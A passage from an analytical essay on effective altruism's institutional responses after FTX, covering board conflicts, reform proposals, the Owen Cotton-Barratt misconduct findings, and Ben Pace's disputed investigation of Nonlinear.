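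The new organisations are legally separate, but many of the same people still run them. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced two boards when it left EV. Its five directors included CEA's chief operating officer, who had previously sat on EV's board, and an employee of Open Philanthropy, EV's main funder. The three trustees of its charitable foundation were the same CEA officer, the chief operating officer of Longview, and EV's general counsel, who was about to move to CEA. These appointments are not improper, and they give the charity people who know the field. But if 80,000 Hours has a dispute with CEA or applies to Open Philanthropy for a grant, some of its board members will have to withdraw from the decision, as Ruth did. If two of the foundation's three trustees had to withdraw, only one would remain.

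For CEA, Robinson planned a board of five once it had left EV, because smaller boards struggle when somebody resigns or has a conflict.

In September 2026 Manifund, a platform outside EV through which donors fund projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, who had admitted her part in the fraud and served a prison sentence. Chen and Carol (2026) disclosed in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she had been working there since July and helping users under the name "Carol". Chen, who had lost money when FTX collapsed, wrote that he believed in redemption and that she had worked to get FTX's creditors repaid in full. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an essay critical of the movement, reported "considerable uproar" over the appointment.

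Chen makes a good argument for giving someone a job after prison, but the delay in telling users is harder to defend. People who move money through a platform have a reasonable interest in knowing that a person convicted of financial fraud works on it and what access to funds she has.

### The 2023 reform project

After FTX collapsed, people on the EA Forum proposed dozens of reforms, from whistleblowing systems to new boards. Julia Wise of the Community Health team set out to sort through them with Ozzie Gooen, who ran a small research institute, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. They estimated the total work at roughly two person-months, most of it by Wise (*Project on organizational reforms in EA*, 2023).

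She interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including current and former leaders, people with board experience, and specialists in whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly all the Forum's posts and comments on reform from the previous year. About a dozen others gave advice in a shared discussion space.

The project produced advice rather than rules. An index, *2023 project on reforms in EA*, lists guidance for boards, material on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, a guide to whistleblowing and other ways to escalate concerns, and reflections from staff at organisations whose leadership had gone badly wrong. The group also privately advised two large organisations on board membership. Both were already reviewing their boards, so it is hard to tell whether the advice made any difference.

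Few of the proposed reforms were clearly beneficial, and thoughtful people disagreed about whether many of them would do more good than harm. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly desirable, but nobody knew how to achieve it. The group also wanted more capacity to investigate suspicious organisations and people, shared work on managing risk, and better human-resources support for small groups, but these projects were too large for it to take on.

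Its original name, the "EA reform taskforce", implied far more than this. Wise and colleagues later called the name a mistake and said they hoped it had not discouraged others.

The main objection was that an insider was leading the project. One commenter pointed out that Wise's own team was under scrutiny for its handling of sexual misconduct, and questioned how a project she led could recommend abolishing the team or notice the blind spots behind its errors. Donald's employer was the movement's largest funder, another likely subject of reform. The commenter also had trouble telling which of several overlapping reviews was responsible for what.

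Wise agreed that she should not evaluate her own team, and said a separate investigation was examining the team's mistakes. She added that outsiders should run projects too, since everyone's position limits them in some way. Gooen thought the group's connections brought advantages as well as limits.

These replies are fair for the work the project did. An insider can write a useful model conflict-of-interest policy and may persuade colleagues to adopt it. The objection would be much stronger if such a project were used to decide whether EA's institutions should keep their present powers, or who should lose a job. The movement did not give that task to Wise's group or to anyone else.

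### Proposals for democratic control

Some critics wanted to change who holds power. In January 2023 a group of anonymous EA members proposed that the movement make its funding decisions collectively, starting with experiments on small amounts of money. Others suggested elected representatives on the boards of central organisations. Their complaint was reasonable, because EV UK's trustees vote among themselves to choose new trustees, and no one outside the board can remove them except through the courts or the regulator.

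One reply was that EA has no membership list to settle who could vote, and any substitute would be easy to dispute. Limiting the vote to people who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge would leave out many who work for low salaries at EA organisations, while letting anyone with a Forum account vote would invite campaigns by people who had joined to influence the vote. Donors could also give their money elsewhere if a vote sent it to projects they thought ineffective.

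A more basic reply is that charities exist to help their beneficiaries. CEA's staff have argued that its conferences should make the world better even when that disappoints members of the community. People in extreme poverty, animals and future generations would have no vote in an election among effective altruists, and members might favour grants to people like themselves. This is a stronger argument against letting grant recipients control the money than against giving members some say over CEA, which handles complaints about them.

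Elections also probably would not have protected EV from FTX. Bankman-Fried was widely admired in the movement until the week his company failed, and in early 2022 voters might well have chosen trustees close to him. A rule requiring new trustees to declare their interests would have helped more. One or two elected trustees on CEA's board could still be worthwhile, because they would have less to lose by asking unwelcome questions about its leaders or its main funder.

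### The missing public investigation

Effective Ventures (EV) commissioned one inquiry of its own, from the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. EV reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and project leaders, knew about the fraud. EV published almost nothing else, saying that more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive attorney-client privilege.

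Mintz's conclusion addresses the most serious charge, knowledge of the fraud, but leaves many lesser ones unanswered. TIME reported in March 2023 that several people had warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. Warnings that he was untrustworthy would not show that anyone knew of a fraud, but they raise the questions of who heard them, whether those people passed them on, and why EA organisations continued to promote him. Neither the Commission nor the criminal court had to answer these questions.

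For months, EV's own rules also prevented people from answering. After the collapse, EV's lawyers advised strongly against public statements, and staff and trustees needed central approval for anything they said about FTX. EV relaxed the policy in stages from late December. MacAskill tried several times to publish an account, but the lawyers advised against it. Robinson later thought it plausible that the policy had saved people from undeserved lawsuits, but accepted that it had seriously damaged trust.

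Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from EV US's board over how EA's leaders had handled FTX, called for an external investigation with public results. In November 2023, Wise and colleagues listed a comprehensive inquiry among promising projects and noted that, as far as they knew, nobody was doing one. Robinson, by then running CEA, opposed the idea the following year. He argued that journalists and courts had already published much of what could be known, and that the people who knew the rest had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet. An investigator would have to promise them anonymity, he said, and a vague, anonymised report would not restore trust. He also doubted that either an insider or an outsider could satisfy the community, and noted that Mintz's investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

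The point about unwilling witnesses is the strongest of these, because an investigator hired by a charity cannot compel anyone to talk, and some of the most important witnesses worked for FTX. The others are weaker. Outsiders regularly investigate unusual institutions, including churches and universities, and they can ask insiders to explain the customs. The cost would be large for a single charity, but the movement's main funder gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The price of Mintz's work also partly reflects EV's need to defend itself against legal claims, which it settled in 2023.

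The complaint is therefore justified, as long as critics accept that an inquiry would probably leave gaps. The inquiry could focus on warnings about Bankman-Fried and what each organisation did with them. A funder could pay for it, and someone from outside EA could decide what to publish. Several leaders, including MacAskill, have published their own reflections, which are useful, but each writer chose which questions to answer.

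## The complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt

On 3 February 2023, while EV's trustees were still dealing with the collapse of FTX, TIME published its article about sexual misconduct in EA. The same day, Julia Wise told the trustees that an unnamed man in the article was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of EV UK. A woman had complained to Wise about him in 2021, but Wise had not told the full board.

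### What TIME reported

TIME interviewed more than 30 people in or around the movement. It checked the seven women's accounts against documents and screenshots, and with others involved and people the women had confided in soon afterwards. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of the women asked the magazine to withhold their names and the men's, because so few people and organisations controlled the best jobs in EA.

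The women blamed the movement as well as the men. They pointed to its large male majority, its mixing of work and sex, and the popularity of polyamory. One said that men at informal gatherings had pressed her three times in a year to join their polyamorous relationships and treated monogamy as less rational.

The longest account concerned a shared house in San Francisco. In late 2021 a former girlfriend of one of its two leaders accused him of sexual misconduct, and the other leader, a woman, said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations and said his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The residents used a shared document to debate what to do. One reasoned that if 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, there was a 27–96% chance of living with somebody who had "done something horrible". Those figures give the chance that a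 group of about 31 people includes at least one such person, which did not help the residents decide whether to believe the two women.

The residents brought in a mediator who, according to the female leader, said "You should never go to the police." The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented. She said she often advised against involving the police because it can be unhelpful and retraumatising, and that she believed the women. Both women filed police reports, and the man stepped down as a leader of the house.

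Wise, answering for CEA, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. She accepted that sexual harassment had occurred in EA but questioned how far the movement was responsible, since some of the accused had only attended an event years earlier. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about a house that CEA did not run, but a poor answer to complaints about a trustee of the charity that CEA was part of.

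Readers disagreed about whether TIME had shown that EA was worse than other communities. Some replied that no journalist could have measured that, and that publishing known cases encourages others to come forward. The focus on polyamory also upset people. One polyamorous woman wrote that the discussion had left her feeling bullied and shamed, and that it now made her feel less safe than sexual harassment did.

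### From the complaint to the resignation

One woman told TIME that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards coveted jobs, had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn she would be staying at his home, and that when she arrived, he told her "he needed to masturbate before seeing me".

In *A statement and an apology*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) confirmed that he was the man and said the incident had happened more than five years earlier. He said they were already friends and had been experimenting with being unusually frank, including about sex. He said he had suggested her for the job but did not work for the organisation or take part in its decision. He later added that he had masturbated before she arrived, and that telling her about it afterwards was extremely poor judgement. His first draft described "feelings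 of mutual attraction", but when she checked it, she told him this had not been her experience. He concluded that she had felt pressure to match his tone because he was older and had more influence in EA, and that it had been his responsibility to notice.

Cotton-Barratt said he was a researcher at the time of the incident. One reader objected that he had left out his roles at CEA. Chana Messinger, then interim head of the Community Health team, looked into these and found that he had worked for CEA's legal entity from about 2014 and had become a part-time adviser to its chief executive in summer 2017. The exact date of the incident is not public, so it is unclear which of these roles he held then. He joined EV UK's board in 2020.

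When the woman came to Wise in 2021, Wise disclosed that she was friends with Cotton-Barratt. He and Wise lived in different countries and were not close, but their families had spent time together. The two women went ahead because neither could think of a better option, though the complainant thought it unhealthy that powerful people in EA were so entangled. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour and alerted several of his colleagues so that they could intervene if it happened again. Researchers he mentored received an email inviting them to raise concerns with Wise. He apologised to the woman, who told Wise she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

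Wise had therefore done what the complainant wanted. But she had already heard about another incident from a third party, and she learned of one more by asking a woman on a hunch. A few months before the article appeared, Cotton-Barratt told Wise that he had made another woman uncomfortable, and Wise did not contact that woman. She later wrote that none of these incidents had seemed as serious on its own, but that she should have paid more attention to the pattern.

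Two members of EV's boards knew part of the story. In 2021 Wise told Toby Ord, then a trustee of EV UK, but only in his role as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. She also gave some details to her manager, Nicole Ross, who was on EV US's board when the article came out.

Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February 2023. On 20 February the four remaining trustees of EV UK, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced his resignation and said they were commissioning an outside investigation. A reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him or removed him from the board if the article had not been published. Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have recognised there was more to do, but that she might not have.

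Some readers also distrusted how the news came out. CEA had just begun a trial on the EA Forum that moved posts about the community into a separate section, so the announcement soon dropped off the front page. The staff responsible said they planned the trial without knowing about the resignation, and they enlarged the section from three posts to five. Their explanation is plausible, but it was hard for anyone at CEA to reassure the public about a case involving its own staff and a trustee of its parent charity.

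### The boards' findings and the ban

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills led the investigation. Its investigators interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women whom Wise knew to have had relevant dealings with him. They also read messages from the time. The boards of EV UK and EV US considered the results together, without Ross, who recused herself. EV published the boards' conclusions in early 2024.

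The boards unanimously found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Several were upset by how often he did this or by what he said. Some found it hard to avoid him, including a woman who was staying at his house. He had withdrawn from at least one professional decision because of a conflict of interest but had not consistently acknowledged other possible conflicts. In at least one case he had continued "repeated unwanted attempts at contact" after being asked to stop. Some of his behaviour came after Wise had told him it was inappropriate. The boards called his behaviour sexual misconduct and concluded that it had caused substantial harm, which he should have been able to predict at least in part.

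EV's boards banned Cotton-Barratt from EV-hosted activities for two years from the date of his resignation. The ban covered jobs, contracts, volunteering, events and membership of EV's shared offices, though he could still visit an office for a specific meeting and post on the EA Forum. He had to complete training on sexual misconduct before taking part again. Staff had to tell the boards about any grant application he made to an EV project, and the boards could veto it. After the ban, he would still need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or join a shared office, and individual projects could continue to exclude him.

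Cotton-Barratt accepted the restrictions and called the overall picture broadly accurate. He wrote that his actions were "wrong and harmful" and that he should have known better. But the finding about repeated contact puzzled him. He believed he knew which woman it concerned. He said he had taken her answer as a settled no and had not realised that she would read some of his later messages as continued interest. One supporter said Cotton-Barratt had written evidence that disproved the finding. Cotton-Barratt did not fully endorse that description, and said he could not show the boards his evidence without revealing who the woman was.

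The restrictions he had earlier placed on himself had also drawn criticism. In his first statement he paused new mentoring, funding recommendations and event organising, and said he would decide with his therapist when to resume. Readers pointed out that he had set no minimum period and that poor judgement had caused the problem. One asked why he had kept hosting residential workshops and hiring junior researchers after he recognised that he handled power badly. The boards' ban largely resolved these objections, at least within EV, because it took the decision about his return away from him.

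The ban ended on 11 February 2025. Neither EV nor CEA appears to have announced whether he has applied to attend overnight events or returned to conferences. In April 2025 he described his blind spots in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, hoping that this might stop others from causing similar harm. Forethought's profile page, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists him as a research consultant and the co-author of nine articles since March 2025. Forethought had left EV the month before the first article appeared, so it no longer needed EV's boards to approve such decisions.

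### What went wrong in the Community Health team

The boards found that the team had handled some reports about Cotton-Barratt reasonably and others badly. They considered suspending or dismissing staff but decided that neither the intent nor the effect of the mistakes justified it. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise in his favour, but the friendship damaged the credibility of her work, and the team had no formal way to pass a case involving a friend to a colleague.

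They also criticised the lack of any rule on when to inform a board and the lack of checks on Wise's decisions. Ross had only partial information, and the rest of the team knew nothing until after the article. Wise and Ross both apologised. Ross said she should have learned more about the case and formed her own view of it, which would probably have prevented some harm.

By then the team had spent months reviewing its methods, advised by seven professionals in fields such as law and human resources and by two people from EA. Messinger announced the main changes in a reply to the boards' findings.

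| What could go wrong | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| One caseworker decides alone | More than one person sees most cases, especially those involving powerful people |
| The caseworker knows the accused | A lower bar for what counts as a conflict of interest, and easier handovers |
| The team misses what other women could tell it | A lower bar for contacting people who have not complained |
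| The accused misunderstands the feedback | More explicit feedback, and automatic reminders to follow up old cases |
| The board does not hear about a trustee | More willingness to escalate to boards, lawyers and HR |
| Different caseworkers hear about the same person | An automatic flag when a name comes up again |

Wise considered second opinions the most important change. In one recent difficult case, she and a colleague each wrote down their questions and proposals before comparing them, which made it less likely that one would defer to the other. But a complainant can still ask a caseworker to keep the details from the rest of the team. Wise regretted not asking the women for permission to consult a colleague about Cotton-Barratt or hand over the case.

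The lower bar for contacting people might have made the biggest difference. Wise thought that if she had approached the woman Cotton-Barratt told her about, she would have learned of conduct that she discovered only after the investigation. But someone who has chosen not to complain may not welcome being contacted. After hearing about the earliest incident, Wise had asked the woman involved whether she wanted to discuss it and received no reply.

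Some incidents were found to have happened after Wise had spoken to Cotton-Barratt. She wished she had told him exactly what to change. A reminder some months later would also have prompted her to check whether he had changed it.

The automatic flag would have done little in this case, because Wise already knew about every report the team had received. It is more useful under the new arrangements, where complaints are spread among several caseworkers and a pattern is easier to miss.

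Handing the case to a colleague would have dealt with the friendship, but Cotton-Barratt would still have been on the board of the charity that employed the whole team. Messinger planned to ask for an independent opinion in such cases, though she was not sure that a suitable outsider would always be willing to give one. The team's current policy still does not guarantee an independent opinion. The boards also ordered the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and escalation, which EV's lawyers would have to approve. A written rule might have made Wise realise that talking to one trustee about his work elsewhere did not count as informing the board.

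One reader worried that the team was only fixing its last mistake with hindsight, and asked what would have helped staff to notice the problem beforehand. Wise again pointed to advice from other caseworkers and managers. This is a good answer because a colleague can question a decision without knowing in advance what kind of mistake to look for.

### Was the ban proportionate?

Several people who knew Cotton-Barratt thought the response too severe, or worried that readers would take him for a predator. A former collaborator supported a temporary ban but called two years "a long time". He blamed Cotton-Barratt's behaviour on difficulty reading other people's feelings, a failure to recognise his own power, and obsessive worry about whether feeling attracted to someone made him a bad person. A pseudonymous woman who had known Cotton-Barratt since her late teens said that he had made her feel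 safe and had once helped her resist a group that was manipulating her. She wanted decisions about exclusion to take account of the good a person does as well as the harm. She also argued that most people have caused comparable and equally avoidable harm of other kinds without being banned.

One commenter went further and denied that it is wrong to express interest in someone with less power. She wrote that turning a man down is always uncomfortable, so if discomfort were enough to justify a ban, hardly any man in EA could attend a conference. Her objection would be strong if the boards had punished a single awkward invitation, but they had found a pattern of behaviour, in situations some of the women could not easily leave. Jeff Kaufman, who disclosed that he is married to Wise, pointed out that the woman TIME interviewed was staying at Cotton-Barratt's house because of a job interview.

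Readers disagreed about how much weight to give the testimonials. One said that a colleague's praise was equally consistent with a man who had overcome a flaw and one who charmed men and harassed women, though she was not claiming that Cotton-Barratt was the second. Others replied that the judgement of someone who knows him must count for something. It is useful mainly as evidence that he meant no harm. Another commenter observed that well-meaning people can do a lot of damage when they underestimate their own power, and that such cases may be more common than deliberate predation. His response to criticism is a better guide to the risk of repetition, and the evidence on that is mixed. He carried on after Wise's feedback, but that feedback was vague, and he has since had therapy and written at length about what he did wrong.

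An organiser who had supported people after other cases of sexual misconduct warned that so much public praise for Cotton-Barratt could discourage women from reporting. Readers who knew him could vouch for him, but nobody could vouch for women whose names they did not know. Cotton-Barratt replied that he believed all the women were honourable, and that it would be "ridiculous" to question their reports of bad experiences. Another commenter suggested that readers first judge the findings as if they concerned an anonymous "senior EA figure", and only then consider what they knew about Cotton-Barratt.

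Severe consequences can also discourage reports. After Cotton-Barratt resigned, one woman wrote that she had once felt comfortable complaining about anything in EA but would now never report anything to the Community Health team. Another said she wanted to be safe without destroying anyone's life. People who want only an apology and a change in behaviour may stay silent if they expect every complaint to end a career.

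A two-year ban seems a moderate penalty. Half of it had passed when the boards announced it, and it left Cotton-Barratt free to work elsewhere and publish. He was a trustee, and some of his behaviour continued after a warning. One commenter thought that many organisations would have cut ties with a former trustee over the incident reported in TIME alone. Another, who had supported complainants at British universities, had seen senior staff discourage formal complaints until the complainants left their jobs. Cotton-Barratt's defenders gave too much weight to the disputed finding about repeated contact, because the other findings, which he broadly accepted, are enough to justify a temporary ban.

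### What outsiders cannot check

EV published a decision and some of its reasons, which is more than most of the groups that investigated Brent Dill did. But only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report. The people interviewed could not read or correct it, though Cotton-Barratt and the Community Health team commented on a draft of the public summary. The summary does not give the number of women, the dates, or how many incidents came after Wise's warning. EV advised readers to be less confident in its conclusions than they would be with all the evidence.

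Cotton-Barratt was not certain that the woman he had in mind had spoken to the investigators, and thought the disputed finding could conceivably be a garbled version of something he had told them himself. One reader suspected that the boards had counted a single woman's complaint about frequency twice. Cotton-Barratt first agreed that this was likely, then thought more than one woman might have felt the same way. A few more details could have settled both questions, but in such a small community a date or a job title might have been enough to identify someone.

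The investigation also relied on Wise to identify which women had relevant experiences, so it could easily have missed someone who had never told her. After EV published the findings, an anonymous former colleague wrote that Cotton-Barratt had treated favourites well and others very poorly, and that the pain "still bites". The comment did not mention sexual advances. Cotton-Barratt said he was sorry, that he would not have described himself that way, and that he wished the person had spoken up at the time.

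EV said it published the summary partly to help projects that were leaving EV, because they would set their own policies without access to the full report. If Cotton-Barratt applies to one of their retreats, the organisers will have to rely on the summary, his own account and whatever the Community Health team is willing to tell them.

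## The published investigation of Nonlinear

Two former workers at Nonlinear, a small organisation that started and supported AI-safety projects, had a complaint about its founders, so there was no body with authority over the organisation that they could turn to. EV's boards, by contrast, had authority over the charity Owen Cotton-Barratt had helped to run and could hire a law firm to investigate him. Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, investigated Nonlinear on his own initiative and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* in September 2023 (Pace, 2023). People in EA still disagree about whether he should have published it.

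Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, who were a couple, founded Nonlinear in 2021. Emerson's brother Drew was the third member of the core team. Emerson paid for most of Nonlinear's work with money from his earlier internet businesses, and in 2022 it also received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $15,000 from Open Philanthropy. The three moved between rented houses around the world once or twice a month. Two workers, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, lived and travelled with them, as some of Leverage's staff had lived with their colleagues. Alice joined the travels in November 2021, began working around February 2022 and left in June. Chloe worked there from January to July 2022.

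### How Pace worked

Pace managed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace, and decided who could visit. When Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit in early 2023, one person warned him that former employees felt the founders had taken advantage of them. He let them come anyway, because he thought a system that banned people on vague anonymous reports would be easy to abuse. During the visit, someone else at the office told him that two of their friends had had terrible experiences at Nonlinear. Pace drafted a one-paragraph warning for the office's chat channel, but this person feared reprisals against the friends and advised him not to post it. In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (Pace, 2023), he wrote that at almost every step he wanted to share what he knew but kept finding legitimate reasons why he couldn't.

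Pace spent about 320 hours on the investigation over six months. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, estimated that the whole team spent somewhat over 1,000 hours. Pace interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, mostly under a promise of strict confidentiality, and read messages, bank information and other documents. On 30 August, Alice and Chloe gave written consent to publication. Pace told Nonlinear of his plans less than a week before the planned date and sent it a list of concerns. About 60 hours before he published, he spoke to the three founders on a call for about three hours. In the post he said he would pay each woman $5,000 of his own money.

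He attached probabilities to his main conclusions. He was 90% confident that both women had taken physical and legal risks they regretted, had come away hurt and worse off, and had needed months to recover. He was 85% confident that they depended on their bosses more than employees did anywhere else he knew of in the field, and 85% confident that they had credible reasons to fear retaliation. Most of the interviews behind these estimates were confidential.

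### The allegations and the reply

Nonlinear responded in December 2023 with *Nonlinear's Evidence*, a long post whose appendix of more than 200 pages contains messages, a contract and other records.

| Allegation in Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe received $1,000 a month plus expenses, under a verbal agreement for pay equivalent to about $75,000 a year | A written contract and recorded interviews set out the stipend and expenses, which it valued at about $70,000 | Both sides agree on the cash; the contract contradicts the claim that the agreement was only verbal |
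| Alice ran out of money, partly while waiting for salary | It paid her on time; she had not filed her expenses, and had told it she earned about $3,000 a month from a business | Payment records contradict part of her account; the reason for the late expenses is unresolved |
| The women could not live apart from the founders, who discouraged contact with family, partners and locals | Alice lived elsewhere for about half her employment; Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five months | The absolute claim looks wrong; how much pressure they felt is unresolved |
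| Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice when she was ill | Woods offered to cook food that was in the house, and later went out to get more | Messages contradict the allegation |
| Woods asked Alice to bring illegal drugs across a border, some of them recreational | She asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy | Both sides agree that she made a request; they dispute what it covered |
| The founders pressed Chloe to drive without a licence | She wanted to learn, and could have taken taxis at their expense | Both sides agree that she drove unlicensed for a month or two; the pressure is unresolved |
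| Woods threatened Alice's career for speaking negatively | Woods warned someone who was spreading falsehoods about her | Both sides agree that she sent a warning; they dispute whether it was justified |

The dispute over pay is partly about how to count benefits. Nonlinear estimated Chloe's pay at $70,000 a year, made up of $12,000 in cash and about $58,000 in rent, food, travel and other benefits. She could not save the benefits or spend them on something else, so the package was worth less to her than it cost Nonlinear. But if she had a clear written contract, she had little reason to complain that Nonlinear had broken its word.

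In September, before Nonlinear's full reply, Chloe had written that neither the contract nor the amount was the real problem. She described having to bargain for ordinary things, such as a lift to a town half an hour away. By her account, Emerson Spartz told her that a laptop he had bought for her work had raised her January pay, though nobody had called it pay at the time. Nonlinear replied that its job advertisement had promised informality and a start-up culture, and that anyone who wanted clear boundaries should have worked somewhere more bureaucratic. Such an advertisement can prepare workers for varied tasks and irregular hours, but they still need to know which purchases count as wages.

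Boundaries were also unclear in private life. Alice began a casual relationship with Drew Spartz, and said Woods told her she would probably have to become monogamous or leave. Woods said she did not object to Alice dating several people, and had even suggested some, but thought it unwise for her to date a colleague and housemate who was also her boss's brother. Woods's advice resembles the workplace rules described earlier, but those rules also apply to the senior person, and separating the couple at work would have been hard because everyone shared a house.

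Nonlinear's position on the drugs seems to have shifted. After the September call, Pace wrote a paraphrase of the founders' views in which they acknowledged asking for "productivity-related and recreational drugs" and said they dropped the request when they learned that the drugs needed a prescription. By December they were describing the drugs as antibiotics and medicine for attention deficit disorder. Pace had reported that Emerson Spartz called the paraphrase a "Good summary!" but left out his next remark, that some points still needed clarification. The omission made readers more likely to take the paraphrase as a full admission.

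Pace cared most about retaliation. Besides the warning to Alice, he cited people who said that Emerson Spartz talked of crushing his enemies and of hiring someone to stalk an opponent. Emerson Spartz denied this and said he had probably been describing what others might do. Nonlinear added that the women had spent a year and a half criticising it around EA and that it had never retaliated. This counts in its favour, but the women could still have had reason to be afraid. Woods's warning, which both sides acknowledge, was enough to frighten someone at the start of their career.

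Nonlinear argued that it is kinder to warn a person who is spreading falsehoods than to expose them without notice. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* replied that Woods could have told people her honest opinion of Alice. The commenter argued that Woods, by offering to keep quiet if Alice did, was either hiding something people ought to know or threatening to mislead them. The reply is persuasive. Woods was entitled to correct specific falsehoods, but a threat to end someone's career can suppress true complaints as easily as false ones.

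Nonlinear's reply also attacked the women's character and discussed their private histories. Readers could not check most of this, and it cannot settle what happened in the house in 2022. The records were more useful. One LessWrong reader had written in September that the post contained far more specific and egregious allegations than he would expect about an organisation that was "weird but basically fine". After reading the reply, he thought the most serious concrete allegations were probably false, and that the rest was the sort of general unhappiness he would expect at such an organisation.

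### A one-sided search and a refused week

The fullest criticism of Pace's method is *Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023), by a pseudonymous law student who worked for a journalism podcast and had no ties to either organisation. It opens with an imaginary *New York Times* reporter who spends six months collecting only bad news about EA, pays two hostile sources and refuses to wait for the other side's evidence. TracingWoodgrains argued that effective altruists would call the result a hit piece, but that most of them had praised Pace for doing much the same.

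Pace's post began by warning that much of its material came from a search for negative information. It asked readers to allow for this, which is hard to do without knowing what he left out. He had not interviewed anyone who joined Nonlinear after the two women left, and he wrongly reported that Alice was the only person to go through its incubator programme. The larger problem was that he had talked for months to two of the only five witnesses to most of the disputed events, but did not put the full list of allegations to the other three until the final week.

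Nonlinear then asked for another week to gather its evidence, and Pace refused. Habryka defended the decision. He said the sources feared retaliation and were most exposed to it while Nonlinear knew about the post but the public did not, because they could not yet show an employer or a friend what the conflict was about. He also estimated that a week's delay would take up about 40 hours of productive time. More generally, he thought such requests add up until nobody publishes anything, and he regretted having kept his doubts about FTX largely to himself.

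The fear of retaliation was a serious reason not to wait, but the danger already existed, because Nonlinear knew who the two women were and that a post was coming. A week's delay would have prolonged it. The objection to the extra work is weaker, since 40 hours is an eighth of the time Pace had already spent. One commenter suggested promising Nonlinear exactly a week and publishing at once if it used the time to threaten people. Habryka doubted that Lightcone would have found out about the threats. The proposal still seems better than an open-ended delay or no delay, because the sources could have reported any threat they received.

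The last day before publication is the hardest part of the investigation to defend. Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, saw a draft and warned that it contained errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted the story about vegan food. Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post, although it was being published online and Pace had time to remove one paragraph.

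TracingWoodgrains and Habryka wrote a hypothetical version of the case and put it to three journalists, who did not know what it was based on. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal thought the decision depended on whether the accused group could quickly produce specific evidence. Helen Lewis said allowing extra time was a judgement call, but warned against promising sources a publication date before an investigation is finished. None of them recommended keeping to the date regardless, though three people are a small sample, and Herzog and Singal were TracingWoodgrains's employers.

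Critics also objected to the $5,000 payments. Most mainstream American newspapers refuse to pay sources because money can give a witness a reason to please the reporter. Pace described the payments as compensation for the women's courage and for dozens of hours of work. He paid after publication, which is better than paying for each new allegation. But readers could not tell when the women first learned of the money.

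### The threat to sue

As publication approached, Emerson Spartz threatened to sue Pace and Lightcone for libel if they published the post as it stood. Libel is written defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Under the general American rule that TracingWoodgrains cited, a person who repeats a defamatory claim is as liable as the one who first made it, even if they name the source and say they don't believe it. Calling the claim an opinion or attaching a probability to it may not protect them either, if the statement still implies a false fact. Public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

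Many readers considered the threat to sue unacceptable, and for some it confirmed Pace's description of Emerson Spartz. But TracingWoodgrains argued that a lawsuit is a legitimate last resort for people who believe they are about to suffer a serious injustice, and that the threat should have prompted Pace to recheck his facts. Others replied that rich people threaten to sue whether or not they have a case, because most critics can't afford to defend themselves.

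Both views have some merit, and much depends on who is being threatened. Lightcone had an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million, and Habryka thought it could pay for a defence. Alice and Chloe probably could not have, and a similar letter to either of them might well have ended the matter. Nonlinear said that it threatened to sue only because Pace would not look at its evidence. It later decided not to sue, saying that a lawsuit would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. No court has ruled on whether anything in the post was defamatory.

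### Pace's method and a law firm's

| | Pace on Nonlinear | Herbert Smith Freehills on Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 320 hours of Pace's time, more from colleagues, and $10,000 for the two women | A law firm's fees, paid by the charity |
| Speed | Six months | About a year until EV published the findings |
| Openness | Detailed allegations, a paraphrased reply and public questions | A summary of the boards' conclusions |
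| Fairness to the accused | A list of concerns and one long call in the last week | An interview, and comments on a draft of the summary |
| Protection of sources | Pseudonyms, though the founders knew who both women were | No names, dates or number of women |
| Power to act | None | The boards could impose a ban |

The law firm's process was fairer to the accused, but Pace's gave the public much more to examine. Because Pace published specific claims, Nonlinear could produce a contract or a message to contradict them. Cotton-Barratt could not answer the finding about repeated contact this way because he was never sure which incident it referred to. But Nonlinear's records appeared three months after the accusations, when many readers had already made up their minds.

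A law firm also needs a client. Nonlinear's founders had little reason to pay for an inquiry into themselves, though a funder could have made one a condition of its next grant. Pace investigated without a client, but the work took more time than most volunteers would accept. He wrote that he would probably not have started if he had known how long it would take.

TracingWoodgrains pointed to a community panel that had investigated an organiser of rationalist meetups. The panel held that an accused person should be told the accusations promptly and have a chance to present evidence and propose witnesses. At the organiser's request, it left out of its report any allegation it could not substantiate. Pace could have followed both practices without a lawyer. Leaving out unsubstantiated allegations would have made his post shorter and perhaps more damaging to Nonlinear, because the founders could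 not have discredited the whole post by disproving its weakest parts.

### What followed

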